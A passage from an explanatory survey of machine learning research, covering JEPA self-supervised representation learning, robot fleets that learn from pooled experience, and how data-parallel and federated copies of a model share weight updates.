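Here λ sets the balance between the two terms. SIGReg checks whether the representations in a batch are spread out like a standard bell curve in every direction. It picks random directions, measures how far each picture's representation lies along each one, and compares the results with the bell curve. If every representation were the same, the measurements along each direction would all be equal and the penalty would be high. Balestriero and LeCun chose this target because nobody knows in advance what tasks the representations will be used for, and they prove that an even spread minimises the worst-case error. LeJEPA reached 79% on ImageNet, and its core takes about 50 lines of code.

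They also wrote that LeJEPA eliminates collapse "by construction", which now looks too strong. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, built batches of 256 representations that used only 32 of 64 dimensions and adjusted them to lower the penalty. The statistical test behind SIGReg accepted 90% of these batches as properly spread out, and it accepted every batch that used 48 dimensions.

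Checking more directions doesn't help, because the batch size limits what the test can detect. Even when the true spread is even, the variance measured along a direction fluctuates by chance, and with 256 pictures the variance of this fluctuation is about 2/256, or 0.008. Confining the representations to 48 of 64 dimensions makes the true variance differ between directions by a similar amount, 0.010, so the test can't distinguish this confinement from chance. With 1,024 pictures, the chance fluctuation drops to 0.002 and the test can detect the confinement. These batches were designed to fool the test, but Das and Chaudhari found that in ordinary training, too, LeJEPA's representations used far fewer dimensions than were available.

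They also object that the two parts of the loss conflict. When the representations of two views of a picture point in different directions, shortening them brings them closer together. The first term therefore favours short representations for ambiguous pictures, whereas the bell-curve target requires length to be unrelated to direction. Their replacement penalty, PolarReg, controls length and direction separately and lets them depend on each other. On ImageNet, it matched the final accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data and ended 1.8 percentage points higher. A better penalty can therefore replace most of the older safeguards, but researchers still need to measure partial collapse.

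### A million hours of video

Video also shows changes over time, so a network can learn from it how things move. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a JEPA on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. Their encoder, a vision transformer with up to a billion weights, cuts a clip into blocks 16 pixels wide, 16 high and two frames long. During training, a predictor estimates the representations of hidden blocks from the visible ones.

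The researchers then froze the encoder and trained small classifiers on it. On Something-Something v2, which tests whether a system recognises movements and not just objects, V-JEPA 2 scored 77.3%. DINOv2, a successor to DINO that learned from still images, scored 50.7% under a similar procedure. On ImageNet, DINOv2 scored slightly higher, at 86.1% to V-JEPA 2's 85.1%. In a third test, Epic-Kitchens-100, the system is given a clip of someone cooking and has to predict what they will do one second after it ends. The right action was among V-JEPA 2's top five guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged over the types of action, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system, which had eight times as many weights. Accuracy fell for actions further in the future.

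Increasing the number of videos from 2 million to 22 million raised the average score on six tests by only 1.0 percentage point, while using a larger encoder raised it by 1.5 points.

At this stage the model could predict what would probably happen next in a video, but could not take a robot's actions into account. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people operated by remote control. The recordings included failed attempts and had no labels showing what the task was or whether it succeeded. They did include seven numbers describing the gripper's position, its angle and how far it was open, and the change in these numbers from one frame to the next served as the action. The predictor uses the current frame and an action to estimate the representation of the next frame. A model that predicts the consequences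 of actions in this way is a learned world model.

To plan, the robot needs a picture of the goal, which the software encodes. The software then searches for a movement in rounds, as Levine and colleagues' grasping system did, but it uses ten rounds of 800 samples each and scores the movements differently. The world model predicts the representation each movement would lead to, and movements score better the closer that representation is to the goal's. The robot makes the movement the search produces, takes a new picture and plans again.

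Assran and colleagues tested this on robot arms in two labs that didn't appear in the training data. The robots picked up a cup in 65% of attempts and a box in 25%. They picked up a cup and moved it to a new place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a vision-language-action model trained on over a million robot recordings and then on the full version of the same dataset, succeeded in 15% and 10% of attempts on the two moving tasks. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked, and for the moving tasks they had to supply pictures of two intermediate steps as well as the final goal.

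### What more robot data adds

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, October 2026) kept the overall design but trained on about a hundred times as much robot data. The data came from 23 public datasets covering 12 kinds of robot, with 6,692 hours of recorded actions. The study trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion weights on top of a newer frozen encoder. The robot received only one picture, of the final state.

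The prediction error fell predictably with the amount of computation C used for training:

L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

A, α and γ are fitted constants, and E is the error that would remain no matter how much computation one added. A curve fitted to models with up to 2 billion weights closely predicted the errors of those with 4 and 8 billion.

In simulation, abilities appeared in a consistent order as training computation increased. Moving the gripper to a target took around 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and doing so while holding an object took about three times as many. Getting around an obstacle took about 10²¹, and no model could push an object towards a target with less than about 10²². The obstacle results were irregular at first, with a model of 300 million weights beating one of a billion. They became regular once Zholus and colleagues trained the models to predict ten steps ahead,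 instead of two, from their own earlier predictions.

On a real robot arm, the largest model grasped objects in 67% of attempts, lifted them in 50%, and picked them up and placed them correctly in 27%. The last figure is lower than V-JEPA 2's, but V-JEPA 2 had pictures of the intermediate steps. Zholus and colleagues also found that their models' errors were already close to E, and concluded that further progress will probably require more varied robot data, not just larger models.

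### Pixels or representations?

Supporters of JEPAs argue that predicting every pixel wastes effort on unpredictable or irrelevant details. Supporters of video generators reply that a model must represent depth, solid objects and motion to produce a convincing video, and that companies have already paid for very large generators to meet commercial demand.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the second case in *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners*. They retrained Wan 2.1, a model that generates video from text, to output properties of an existing video, such as the distance from the camera to each point. To compare ways of pretraining, they trained several models on the same 7,500 computer-generated videos to estimate distance. The average error was 28% of the true distance for a V-JEPA model with 0.6 billion weights, 12% for a Wan model with 1.3 billion, and 9%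 for one with 14 billion.

Size explains some of this gap, and Wan also learned from text descriptions of videos, while V-JEPA did not. VideoMAE V2, which learned by masked reconstruction, is a fairer comparison. A VideoMAE V2 model the same size as the V-JEPA model had an error of 17.5%. For estimating distance, predicting pixels seems to produce better representations.

The results were different for robot control, where Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, a video generator they had retrained on the same robot data. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never succeeded in moving a cup to a new place. Its slowness was part of the problem, because it limited them to a tenth as many samples per round as with V-JEPA 2. In *V-JEPA Policy*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training the same robot control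 system on top of different frozen encoders. V-JEPA's representations worked better than those from DINO-style training or reconstruction, and the advantage grew when test conditions differed from the training data.

*A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (Englert and Dubbelman, 2026) compared objectives by training the same image encoder on the same videos for 80,000 steps with each. DINOv2's objective, which belongs to neither camp, did best overall. Adding masked video reconstruction to it improved classification and object outlining, but made the system worse at tracking points and working out how the camera had moved. Reconstruction normally needs long training, so 80,000 steps probably put it at a disadvantage. The evidence so far suggests that the best objective depends on the task, but none of these comparisons matched data, model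 size and text descriptions at large scale.

### How much human guidance remains?

Lao (2026) argues in *Position* that people still play a part in the training that researchers often call "unsupervised". Photographers put the main object in the middle of the picture, and an image search for "cup" returns mostly cups with the handle on the right. A network trained on such pictures learns from these choices even if nobody has labelled anything. People also use their knowledge to choose which versions of a picture the network should treat as equivalent. Treating a picture and its mirror image as equivalent is sensible for cats but harmful for road signs, because mirroring can reverse a sign's meaning.

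Lao's main evidence is that DINO-type models improve when trained on more pictures of single objects, but get worse when the added pictures show more general scenes. That fits the argument, since two crops of a busy street may have nothing in common. However, the models were tested on ImageNet, which consists mostly of pictures of single objects, so some of the drop may come from training on pictures less like those in the test.

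V-JEPA 2 provides clearer evidence. Its designers set the share of each data source by hand and selected YouTube scenes that resembled those in several existing datasets of human actions. In a comparison using only the YouTube data, this selection raised the average score by 1.4 percentage points, more than increasing the number of videos from 2 million to 22 million did.

These networks learn without labels but not without human guidance, since people choose the video sources and selection rules. Making those choices for 22 million videos is far less work than labelling each one. One could object that every learning system depends on human choices, so the distinction between labels and guidance means little. Lao agrees that every system depends on such choices but considers this a reason to state them openly. Lao also points out that some of the structure comes from the world rather than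 from people, such as the way a moving object separates from its background.

### What watching cannot teach

In videos of people carrying glasses, nearly all the glasses stay intact, because people grip them with about the right force. A network could learn from these videos that a glass in a hand usually stays whole, but not how hard to squeeze, since video doesn't record force and almost never shows what happens when someone squeezes too hard. Watching people shows what tends to follow the actions they chose, but a robot also needs to know what would follow other actions, and how its own motor commands correspond to movements in the picture.

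Systems can recover some of this from video. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 200 works on world models, describes Genie, which worked out a set of actions from unlabelled internet videos and generated simple 2D games that respond to them. But a robot would still have to learn which of its motor commands produces which of those actions. The survey also warns that current world models reproduce patterns in their training data and don't calculate outcomes from physical laws, so the same action can have different results at different times.

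Even with recorded actions, the correspondence can be rough. In one of V-JEPA 2's tests, the correct move was 10 centimetres to one side, but the model gave its best score to a move of about 5 centimetres in the same direction. The robot's base was often out of the camera's view, which made it hard to infer which way a command would move the arm.

Watching video can still reduce how much a robot has to learn by acting. Zhang and colleagues first trained their predictor on videos of robot arms with written instructions but no motor commands, then trained the full system on demonstrations that included the commands. This raised success on a simulated test with altered conditions from 79.25% to 91.50%, while training longer on the demonstrations gave 81.64%. On two real tasks for a two-armed robot, success rose from 45% to 80%. The videos showed robots, so videos of people might help less. Recordings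 that include actions are much scarcer than video. RoboJEPA's 23 datasets together contain less than 1% as many hours as the video used to train V-JEPA 2.

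## How do robots learn from one another's experience?

Recordings that pair images with motor commands have to come mostly from robots, and one robot can produce at most 24 hours of them a day. A fleet of 96 robots can produce that much in 15 minutes. The extra recordings are useful only if each robot can learn from what happened to the others.

Most robot fleets share experience through the same loop. Each robot runs a copy of the current policy and records its camera images, joint positions, actions, and whether the attempt succeeded. It sends the record to a shared store. A training program uses the records from all the robots to update the policy's weights, and the robots download the new version. Some other systems instead train several copies separately and average their weights.

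### Doors and RoboCat

In 2016, Levine and colleagues ran up to 14 grasping arms at a time at Google, using a slow version of this loop with four updates in two months. Two related experiments that year taught robot arms to open doors. Shixiang Gu and colleagues updated the policy continuously while the arms practised, and training took less time when they pooled attempts from several arms. Ali Yahya and colleagues trained one camera-based policy on data from four robots. It generalised better and took less time to train than a policy trained with a single robot.

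RoboCat, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, learned to do new tasks and control new robot arms in a five-step cycle. People first controlled a robot remotely to record 100 to 1,000 demonstrations of the new task. The developers trained a copy of RoboCat on these demonstrations, and the copy then practised the task about 10,000 times. They added the demonstrations and the practice records to the main dataset, and trained a new RoboCat on all of it. After 500 demonstrations of each task, the first version succeeded 36% of the time on tasks that were new to it, and a later version more than doubled that rate. But the later version had also learned from a wider range of human demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't show how much the practice contributed.

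### An algorithm for 96 robots

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) describes the largest experiment of this kind so far. The researchers trained policies with up to 96 two-armed robots from the Chinese company AgiBot, using an approach they call Collective Experience Learning. The five tasks were putting flowers in a vase, folding a T-shirt, plugging in a charger and unplugging a phone, fastening screws in a stool, and packing a phone and its accessories into a box. Packing takes two to three minutes, and an early mistake can spoil the rest.

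Each task had its own policy, which started from π0, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The policies produced one second of movement at a time for both arms. People first demonstrated the task by remote control. They then watched the robots try it and took over when something was going wrong, and the policy learned from these corrections. Policies trained only on the demonstrations had a mean success rate of 36.3% across the five tasks, and training on the corrections raised it to 81.0%.

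After that, the policy learned only from actions the robots had chosen themselves. Operators marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the table.

A policy can improve by imitating only those of its own attempts that are labeled as successes, even if nobody knows which actions work better. Suppose a policy uses a careful grip in half its attempts and a hasty grip in the other half, and the careful grip works 90% of the time and the hasty one 50%. In 100 attempts, it will succeed about 45 times with the careful grip and 25 times with the hasty one, for an overall success rate of 70%. A policy that imitates only those successes will use the careful grip 45/70, or 64%, of the time, and its success rate will rise to about 76%. Another round raises it to about 81%.

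In a long task, however, most of each successful recording shows steps the policy already performs well. Yu and colleagues use failures to find the parts that need more practice. When an attempt fails, their software does the following:

1. It takes a clip of up to three seconds that ends a third of a second before the recording does. The operator's label doesn't show when things went wrong, so the timing of the clip is a guess.
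2. It represents each frame of the clip by the output of a frozen copy of the policy's vision network, together with the positions of the robot's joints.
3. It compares the clip with every successful recording in the store, whichever robot made it. It pairs each frame of the clip with a frame of the recording, in order, and the recording may run at the same pace or take up to twice as long. The average distance between paired frames measures the mismatch.
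4. It keeps the best-matching stretch from each of the ten closest recordings and adds one second before and after.
5. It makes training use the actions in those stretches more often.

For the last step, every one-second sequence of successful actions has a priority w, and the chance that training picks a sequence is proportional to its priority. Each failure that finds a match changes the priorities by

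w ← 0.88 · w + (share of the sequence that lies inside a retrieved stretch)

A new sequence starts with a priority of 0.5. If it lies entirely inside a retrieved stretch, its priority becomes 0.44 + 1 = 1.44. An unretrieved sequence falls to 0.44, so training will pick the retrieved one about three times as often. The extra priority halves after five or six further updates unless the software retrieves the sequence again in response to new failures. In one example, a robot kept adjusting the lid of the phone box until it toppled over. The software found recordings of successful lid placements, and training concentrated on those. Training never uses the failed actions as examples to imitate.

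Yu and colleagues also analysed why this should help, using a simplified task made of separate stages. If stage k fails with probability φₖ and the task succeeds only when every stage does, the success rate is

J = (1 − φ₁)(1 − φ₂) … (1 − φₙ)

In their model, a small training step on a successful example from stage k raises J in proportion to φₖ², the square of that stage's failure rate. An example from a stage that fails 20% of the time raises J four times as much as one from a stage that fails 10% of the time. The failure rate is squared because improving a stage helps more when the stage fails often, and an example changes the policy more when the policy was less likely to do the right thing. The proof covers a single small update and assumes that retrieval favours the stages that fail most, so experiments are needed to show whether the method works in practice.

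### What the 96-robot experiment found

Yu and colleagues tested each policy 120 times, on two robots that had contributed no training data. The table gives the success rates before the fleet started learning from its own attempts and afterwards with the smallest and largest fleets they tried.

| Task | Starting policy | Smallest fleet | Largest fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 98.3% | 96.7% (4 robots) | 99.2% (16 robots) |
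| T-shirt | 85.8% | 83.3% (4 robots) | 98.3% (16 robots) |
| Phone charging | 60.0% | 40.0% (2 robots) | 97.5% (16 robots) |
| Stool | 81.7% | 75.0% (8 robots) | 93.3% (32 robots) |
| Phone packaging | 79.2% | 50.8% (4 robots) | 98.3% (96 robots) |

With the largest fleets, the mean success rate rose from 81.0% to 97.3%, eliminating about six in seven failures. Six people who did the same tasks by remote control succeeded 80.7% of the time on average, though their success rates on phone packaging ranged from 25% to 95%.

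The smallest fleet made the policy worse on every task. The drop for flowers and T-shirts was only two or three trials out of 120, which could be chance, but the other drops were larger. Eight robots improved the policy on the first three tasks but lowered success from 81.7% to 75.0% on the stool and from 79.2% to 70.8% on phone packaging. Yu and colleagues suggest that small fleets had too few successes to cover all the ways the policy failed.

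The success rate on phone packaging rose to 86.7% with 16 robots, 92.5% with 32, 95.0% with 64 and 98.3% with 96. In the last step, failures fell from six to two in 120 trials, which is weak evidence that the final 32 robots helped.

It also isn't clear that the number of robots itself mattered. Every robot collected data for the same length of time, so 96 robots provided about six times as much experience as 16. That experience was also more varied, since even robots of the same model differ in calibration and in how they execute a movement. Running 16 robots for six times as long would separate the effect of more data from the effect of more varied data, but the study doesn't include such a run.

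An earlier stage of the same study provides some evidence that variety helps. When the policy for phone charging learned from human corrections on a single robot, its success on the two test robots fell from 15.8% to 0.8%. For the stool, it fell from 63.3% to 1.7%. The corrections probably taught the policy to rely on peculiarities of one robot, its surroundings and its operator. With corrections from four robots, success rose to 59.2% for phone charging and 80.0% for the stool.

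The retrieval step was essential. When Yu and colleagues switched it off in the 16-robot phone packaging run and trained on all successes equally, the policy succeeded in only 64.2% of trials, 22.5 points worse than with retrieval and 15 points worse than before the fleet's training began. The calculation with the two grips, which showed that imitating successes should help, assumes unlimited data from the current policy, but the real store held a limited number of recordings, many from older versions of the policy.

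The method was also sensitive to its settings. Leaving out the extra second on each side of a retrieved stretch lowered success to 57.5%, and sending updates to the robots every 100 training steps instead of every 500 lowered it to 75.0%. Four of the six altered versions did worse than the starting policy. A larger fleet might make these settings matter less, but Yu and colleagues ran these comparisons only with 16 robots.

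Their method also did better than two others, RLT and RECAP, on every task, by about 12 points on average. This is weak evidence about which algorithm is better, because the methods used such different amounts of new experience. For phone packaging, RLT practised on one robot for about 40 attempts, RECAP used 458 new attempts along with the recordings from the earlier training, and the 96-robot run used 9,834 attempts.

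### What people still had to do

The 96-robot run lasted just under eight hours, including an hour for lunch. A robot or its computer had a fault about every 22 minutes, but the software restarted only the affected robots, and the fleet lost just 1.3% of its time to faults. The robots also worked at their own pace. From the recorded timings, Yu and colleagues estimated that the fleet would have collected only a third as many attempts if every policy update had waited for all the robots to finish an attempt.

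Outside the lunch break, the fleet completed 24 attempts a minute, and operators had to judge each one, reset the table afterwards and watch for safety. The method does not need skilled people to demonstrate or correct movements during this stage, but the remaining human work still grows with the number of attempts.

Judging the attempts is probably easier to automate than resetting the task. The 2016 grasping arms labelled their own attempts by comparing photographs of the bin, and a vision model might be able to check whether a box contains everything and is properly closed. To reset the task, a robot would have to take the phone, charger, cable and manual out of the box and put each one back in its place. A robot doing useful work wouldn't need to do this, since the next box would arrive anyway. But Yu and colleagues ran their fleet at a single collection site, so their experiment doesn't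 show how much usable experience robots would produce at work.

### Human corrections and learned critics

In two other studies from 2026, people helped correct the robots. Both studies also used AgiBot robots, and AgiBot researchers took part in all three, so nobody has yet reproduced these results on an independent fleet.

*SOP* (January 2026) presented a system in which a person could take over from a robot that was about to fail. The robot uploaded its own attempts and the person's corrections, and received an updated policy within seconds or tens of seconds. In a test on restocking groceries, the success rate after 180 minutes was 80.5% with one robot, 88.7% with two and 92.5% with four.

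More robots also saved time. One robot needed 173.6 minutes to reach 80% success, two needed 126.5 and four needed 71.7. The researchers describe this as near-linear scaling, which somewhat overstates the gain. Four robots were 2.4 times as fast as one, and together they used 287 minutes of robot time, compared with 174 for a single robot. The extra robot time may be acceptable to a company that needs a working policy quickly.

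The supply of good corrections limits this approach. When Yu and colleagues trained their starting policies in a similar way, going from 8 robots to 16 lowered the success rate on the stool task from 80.0% to 63.3%. They suggest that people couldn't monitor and correct so many robots well.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, combined occasional corrections with a way to learn from failures directly. Their system trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate how likely a movement is to lead to eventual success. The attempt gets a label only at the end, so the critic has to work out which earlier movements deserve the credit. It does this by moving its estimate for each movement towards

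target = r + γᴴ · V(next situation)

Here r is the reward, which stays at 0 until the attempt succeeds. H is the number of time steps in the movement, and γ is a discount that makes quicker success worth more. V is the value of the situation after the movement, which the system bases on the critic's own estimates for the actions robots have taken in such situations. If a bad grip on a teapot leads to situations from which the robot usually spills the tea, the estimate for that grip falls, even though the spill comes much later. The policy then shifts towards movements with high estimates.

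Robots in a fleet get very different results in similar situations, and a simple average can hide a strategy that works well but is rare. The system therefore learns the whole distribution of values and uses a point near the middle, choosing a lower point when the distribution is broad. On the long tasks, replacing this method with a single learned value reduced the score from 0.91 to 0.78.

Wang and colleagues trained one policy for eight tasks with 16 robots. Four tasks involved restocking groceries, and the other four, such as making tea or a cocktail, took three to five minutes each. Four hours of practice, or about 60 robot-hours, raised the average score from 0.88 to 0.95. Training on human corrections without a critic reached 0.85. These scores aren't quite success rates, because evaluators scored each step of the long tasks separately and gave half marks for a step with minor flaws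 or one retry. A robot that completes seven of eight steps perfectly scores 0.875, even if it doesn't finish the task.

A critic may also help a policy improve at tasks it hasn't practised. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, tested this in November with simulated robots that picked up household objects. Each task was to pick up one object in one room, and the researchers trained on between 1 and 144 tasks, with 200 attempts at each. They compared three methods: imitating successful attempts, leaving the policy unchanged and using a critic to choose the best of 32 proposed movements, and training the policy to produce movements the critic rates highly.

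After training on a single task, the policies got worse at picking up new objects. After training on many tasks, the two methods that used a critic improved on the starting policy by up to 58 percentage points in new rooms and up to 39 points on new objects. Imitating successful attempts generalized far less. Varying the objects helped more than varying the rooms, probably because a new object can require a different grip, while a new room mostly changes what the robot sees.

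The robots improved most on new objects that resembled the training objects. For example, they got better at picking up forks and knives once training included spatulas. Changing the policy's weights could also make it perform worse. After training on 144 tasks, the policy trained towards the critic's preferences succeeded with wine bottles 12% of the time, compared with 44% for the unchanged policy with a critic choosing its movements. On LIBERO, a second set of simulated tasks that differed more from one another, the researchers found forgetting and no improvement on new tasks.

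These results suggest a limit to Collective Experience Learning, which imitates successes and has no critic. Yu and colleagues tested each policy only on the task it had practised. A fleet that gets very good at packing phones may not improve at packing shoes.

### Passing a skill to a different body

In all three AgiBot studies, the robots that learned together were the same model. The joint angles that let one arm fold a shirt can be useless for another with longer links or a different gripper. RoboEarth avoided this problem in 2011 by sharing only the general steps and having people program the movements for each robot.

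Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, used training to bridge the gap between different robots. Their vision-language-action model, which the robotics company Physical Intelligence presented in April, has about 5 billion weights. It learned from many kinds of robot, videos of people, and material from the web. The researchers had no laundry-folding data from the UR5e, a large industrial arm. Nearly all their folding data came from smaller, lighter robots, but they had recorded the UR5e doing other things, such as putting a bag in a backpack. The model could therefore use the other robots' data to learn how shirts fold and the UR5e's data to learn how that arm moves.

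A pair of UR5e arms running the model folded shirts successfully in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced operators, who were also folding shirts with these arms for the first time, succeeded in 80.6%. On average, the operators completed 90.9% of the task and the model completed 85.6%. The model also adapted its grip to the larger arm. In the training data, people operating smaller robots often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but on the UR5e the model gripped from straight above, which suits that arm better.

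As part of the method, a separate image generator gives the policy a picture to aim for. It takes the robot's current view and an instruction such as "pick up the sleeve", and produces a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. The picture includes the robot's own gripper, so the goal matches the body the policy controls. Adding these pictures made folding on the UR5e more successful.

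The model also learned from the recorded attempts of earlier models, including some that had each become expert at a single task. Many of these attempts were slow or unsuccessful. During training, each recording came with labels giving a quality score from 1 to 5, the length of the attempt and a marker for mistakes. In use, the software sets the labels to quality 5, high speed and no mistakes. The labels let the model learn from poor attempts without reproducing them, whereas Collective Experience Learning never trains on the actions of a failed attempt. As the researchers added more lower-quality recordings, a version with the labels kept improving at folding laundry, while a version without them could get worse.

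Performance still drops when a task or a combination of task and robot is new. Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60–80% in such cases, compared with over 90% for many familiar tasks. They also say they can't be certain what is new to the model, because the training data is too large and varied to rule out similar examples. This doubt applies less to the shirt result than to most, since they know they collected no folding data on that arm. The result is good evidence that robots can pass skills to a different body, but both kinds of robot had two arms with simple two-fingered grippers, so it may not carry over to five-fingered hands.

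### Real fleets or simulated ones?

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Kyle Vedder, one of the researchers behind π0.7, expects most of the progress to come from practice in simulation. He argues that robots will follow the path of language models, which first learned by imitating huge amounts of text and then became much more reliable by practising on problems where a program could score the answer. He thinks that imitation alone will leave robots unreliable, as it did language models, and that people can't keep correcting robots on every new task. He has "a high degree of confidence" that the solution is to recreate real situations in a traditional simulator, let the policy practise there, and transfer it back to real robots.

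Simulation has large practical advantages. A simulated table resets instantly, and the program can check whether the box is closed. Korniak and colleagues' largest experiment required 28,800 attempts for each method, about three times what 96 robots managed in a day. Running it on physical robots would also have required setting up 144 combinations of objects and rooms. If variety is what makes skills carry over to new tasks, simulation is a much easier way to get it.

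The *SOP* results give some support to the other half of Vedder's argument, that large-scale imitation is important. The researchers started with policies trained on an eighth, a half or all of about 160 hours of data, and the policies trained on more data also ended up better. Fleet practice added to what the policies had learned by imitation but didn't replace it.

The same study also shows why real practice is hard to replace. Adding 80 hours of human demonstrations to the medium-sized dataset raised success only from 57.6% to 61.2%, whereas three hours of practice with corrections raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. Demonstrations mostly show what happens when things go well, but a robot needs to learn to handle the situations that its mistakes lead to, and its own attempts contain them. Vedder could reply that a simulator would produce those situations too, which is true if it gets the physics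 right. But the comparison with language models is weakest here, because a simulated plug only approximates the friction and play of a real one, while a program that checks a proof works on the proof itself. The robots in Yu and colleagues' experiment had to handle flexible flower stems, cloth and tight connectors, all of which are hard to simulate.

His objection to constant human correction applies to *SOP* but only partly to Collective Experience Learning, which needed no corrections after the starting policy. It still needed people for labels and resets, and it needed a separate policy for each task.

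At present, the case for fleets is stronger for making a real robot reliable at a particular task. The case for simulation rests more on breadth, and because Korniak and colleagues tested only in simulation, their results don't show how much of the improvement would carry over to a real arm. A direct comparison would train two copies of one policy on equal budgets, one using real robots and people to reset them, the other using simulators and people to build the scenes. It would then test both on real robots that neither had used, on practised tasks and new ones. If simulated practice worked as well for plugs and cloth, Vedder would be right about where to invest. If it fell behind mainly on those, fleets would still be needed for tasks that depend on delicate contact, even if simulation took over the rest.

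The answer could also change as robots start doing paid work. A data collection site has to pay for its robots, building and operators, whereas a robot packing phones commercially produces records as a by-product. Those records would be cheap if the workplace also supplied the success labels, for example through a later inspection of the box, though each record might improve the policy less than a simulated attempt would.

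## How do copies of one model pool what they learn?

Robots in a fleet usually send their recordings to one training program. Copies of a model can also each learn from their own data and exchange only the changes to their weights. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, considers this one of the main advantages of digital intelligence over biological intelligence.

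Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, notes that exactly the same model can run on many machines. Thousands of identical copies can each train on a different dataset and then average their weight changes, so every copy benefits from all the data. "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it," he said in 2023, as quoted by Brown in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. People can't pool what they learn this way because no two brains have the same connections, so they have to teach one another through words and imitation.

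Hinton often compares speech with weight sharing by counting the bits each transfers. According to a lecture summary by Stellar Moments, a spoken sentence conveys roughly 100 bits, while copies that average their weights can share a billion. In an interview excerpt from CEOInterviews, *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he puts the figure for weight sharing at around a trillion bits for a model with a trillion connections. His figure for speech is plausible, since Clark (2024) describes Caltech research that put human information throughput at about 10 bits per second, a rate at which 100 bits would take ten seconds.

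These numbers measure how much data the copies send, not how much they learn. A set of weight changes takes up the same space whatever it contains. If a thousand copies study the same page in the same way, they send a thousand identical updates and end up with what one copy would have learned alone. A sentence can be short because the listener already knows most of what it refers to, so the four words "The bridge is closed" can change a driver's whole route.

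### Why averaging works

Suppose K copies have the same weights, and each computes a gradient from its own batch of b examples. If ∇ℓ(x) is the gradient for a single example x, copy k gets

gₖ = (1/b) · Σᵢ ∇ℓ(xₖᵢ)

and the mean over all the copies is

(1/K) · Σₖ gₖ = (1/(K·b)) · Σₖ Σᵢ ∇ℓ(xₖᵢ)

The right-hand side is the gradient that one machine would get from all K·b examples together. Every copy then makes the same change to its weights, so the copies stay identical and end up with the same weights that one bigger computer would have. This is data-parallel training, the standard way to train large language models.

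Averaging the copies' gradients gives a more accurate gradient. Each batch is only a sample, so its gradient differs by chance from the true gradient, the average over all the data the examples come from. If the examples are independent, averaging across K copies divides the variance of this error by K and its typical size by √K. A hundred copies therefore make the error ten times smaller, and ten thousand make it a hundred times smaller.

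### When more copies stop helping

Even a perfect gradient only gives the best direction at the current weights, and the slope changes as the weights move. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out what this implies for the number of training steps. A small step lowers the loss in proportion to its length, but the curvature of the loss and the noise in the gradient add a penalty that grows with the square of the length. With a noisier gradient, the best step is shorter and achieves less. If every step has the best length, then

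steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + N/B)

where B is the total batch size across all copies and N is the gradient noise scale. In its simplest form, N is the variance of single-example gradients, added up over all the weights, divided by the squared length of the true gradient. A batch of N examples gives a gradient whose noise is as large as its signal.

For example, suppose N is 1,000 and each copy processes 100 examples per step.

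| Copies | Total batch size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Examples processed, per minimum step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 11 | 1,100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1.1 | 11,000 |

Going from one copy to ten cuts the number of training steps by a factor of 5.5. Going from ten to a hundred cuts it by a factor of only 1.8 and takes 5.5 times as much computation. No number of copies could make training more than 11 times as fast as with one.

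The useful number of copies depends heavily on the task. McCandlish and colleagues found that the largest efficient batch ranged from 20 images for a small network learning to compress pictures of house numbers to more than 10 million observations for agents playing the team video game Dota 2. That limit typically grew at least tenfold during training. Early on, most examples change the weights in similar ways, but the errors that remain later differ more between examples. Hinton's thousands of copies are therefore most useful for hard tasks and late in training.

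The noise scale is less reliable for predicting how many copies a modern language model can use. The theory assumes plain gradient descent and, in its simplest form, a loss that curves equally in every direction. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) continued training from saved versions of two language models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, to measure directly the largest batch that didn't noticeably raise the loss. This limit started near zero and levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens (words or word fragments). The noise scale underestimated this limit by several orders of magnitude. By starting with a small batch and doubling it twice, they trained the smaller model in 43% fewer steps and reached a slightly lower loss.

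*OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) then compared the two quantities over 433 training runs. The noise scale tended to be too high for image classification and too low for models that generate text or images. Larger batches do bring diminishing returns, but researchers have to run experiments to find the batch size where these begin.

### Training apart for longer

Data-parallel copies have to communicate after every step, which requires very fast connections. In federated averaging, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2017, each copy takes several steps on its own data before sending its weight changes. Its original purpose was to learn from data on many consumer devices without collecting that data in one place.

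If the copies take more than one step between exchanges, averaging their updates no longer gives the gradient on the combined data, because after the first step the copies compute their gradients at different weights. Suppose a model has a single weight w, which starts at 0. On copy A's data the loss is 9(w − 1)², and on copy B's it is (w + 1)². The total is lowest at w = 0.8. If the copies average their gradients after every small step, w moves steadily towards 0.8. But if each copy trains until its own loss is zero, A ends at 1 and B at −1, and their average is 0, because averaging the final weights counts both copies equally even though A's loss rises nine times as steeply.

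The question is how long copies can train apart before this does serious damage. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, found that language models tolerate hundreds of steps. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, repeats four operations:

1. Every copy starts from the same weights θ.
2. Copy k trains on its own share of the data for H steps, typically 500, and ends at θₖ.
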